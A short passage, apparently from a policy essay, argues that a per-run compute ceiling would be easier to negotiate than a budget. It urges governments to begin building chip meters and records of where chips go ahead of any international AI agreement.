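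*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) considers major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. That seems right for a numerical limit, although the Hugging Face break-in was already serious enough to change what company leaders say in public. A per-run ceiling would be easier to negotiate than a budget, because governments could apply the same number to everyone without dividing up a total or opening every experiment to inspection.

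The tools that the employees asked for would be useful even if an agreement is years away. If an incident changed leaders' minds, they could send inspectors into known data centres within months, but they could not quickly obtain tested chip meters or a reliable record of where chips had gone. Governments could start that record now, before agreeing on any limit. For each year they wait, inspectors would later have to find millions more chips.
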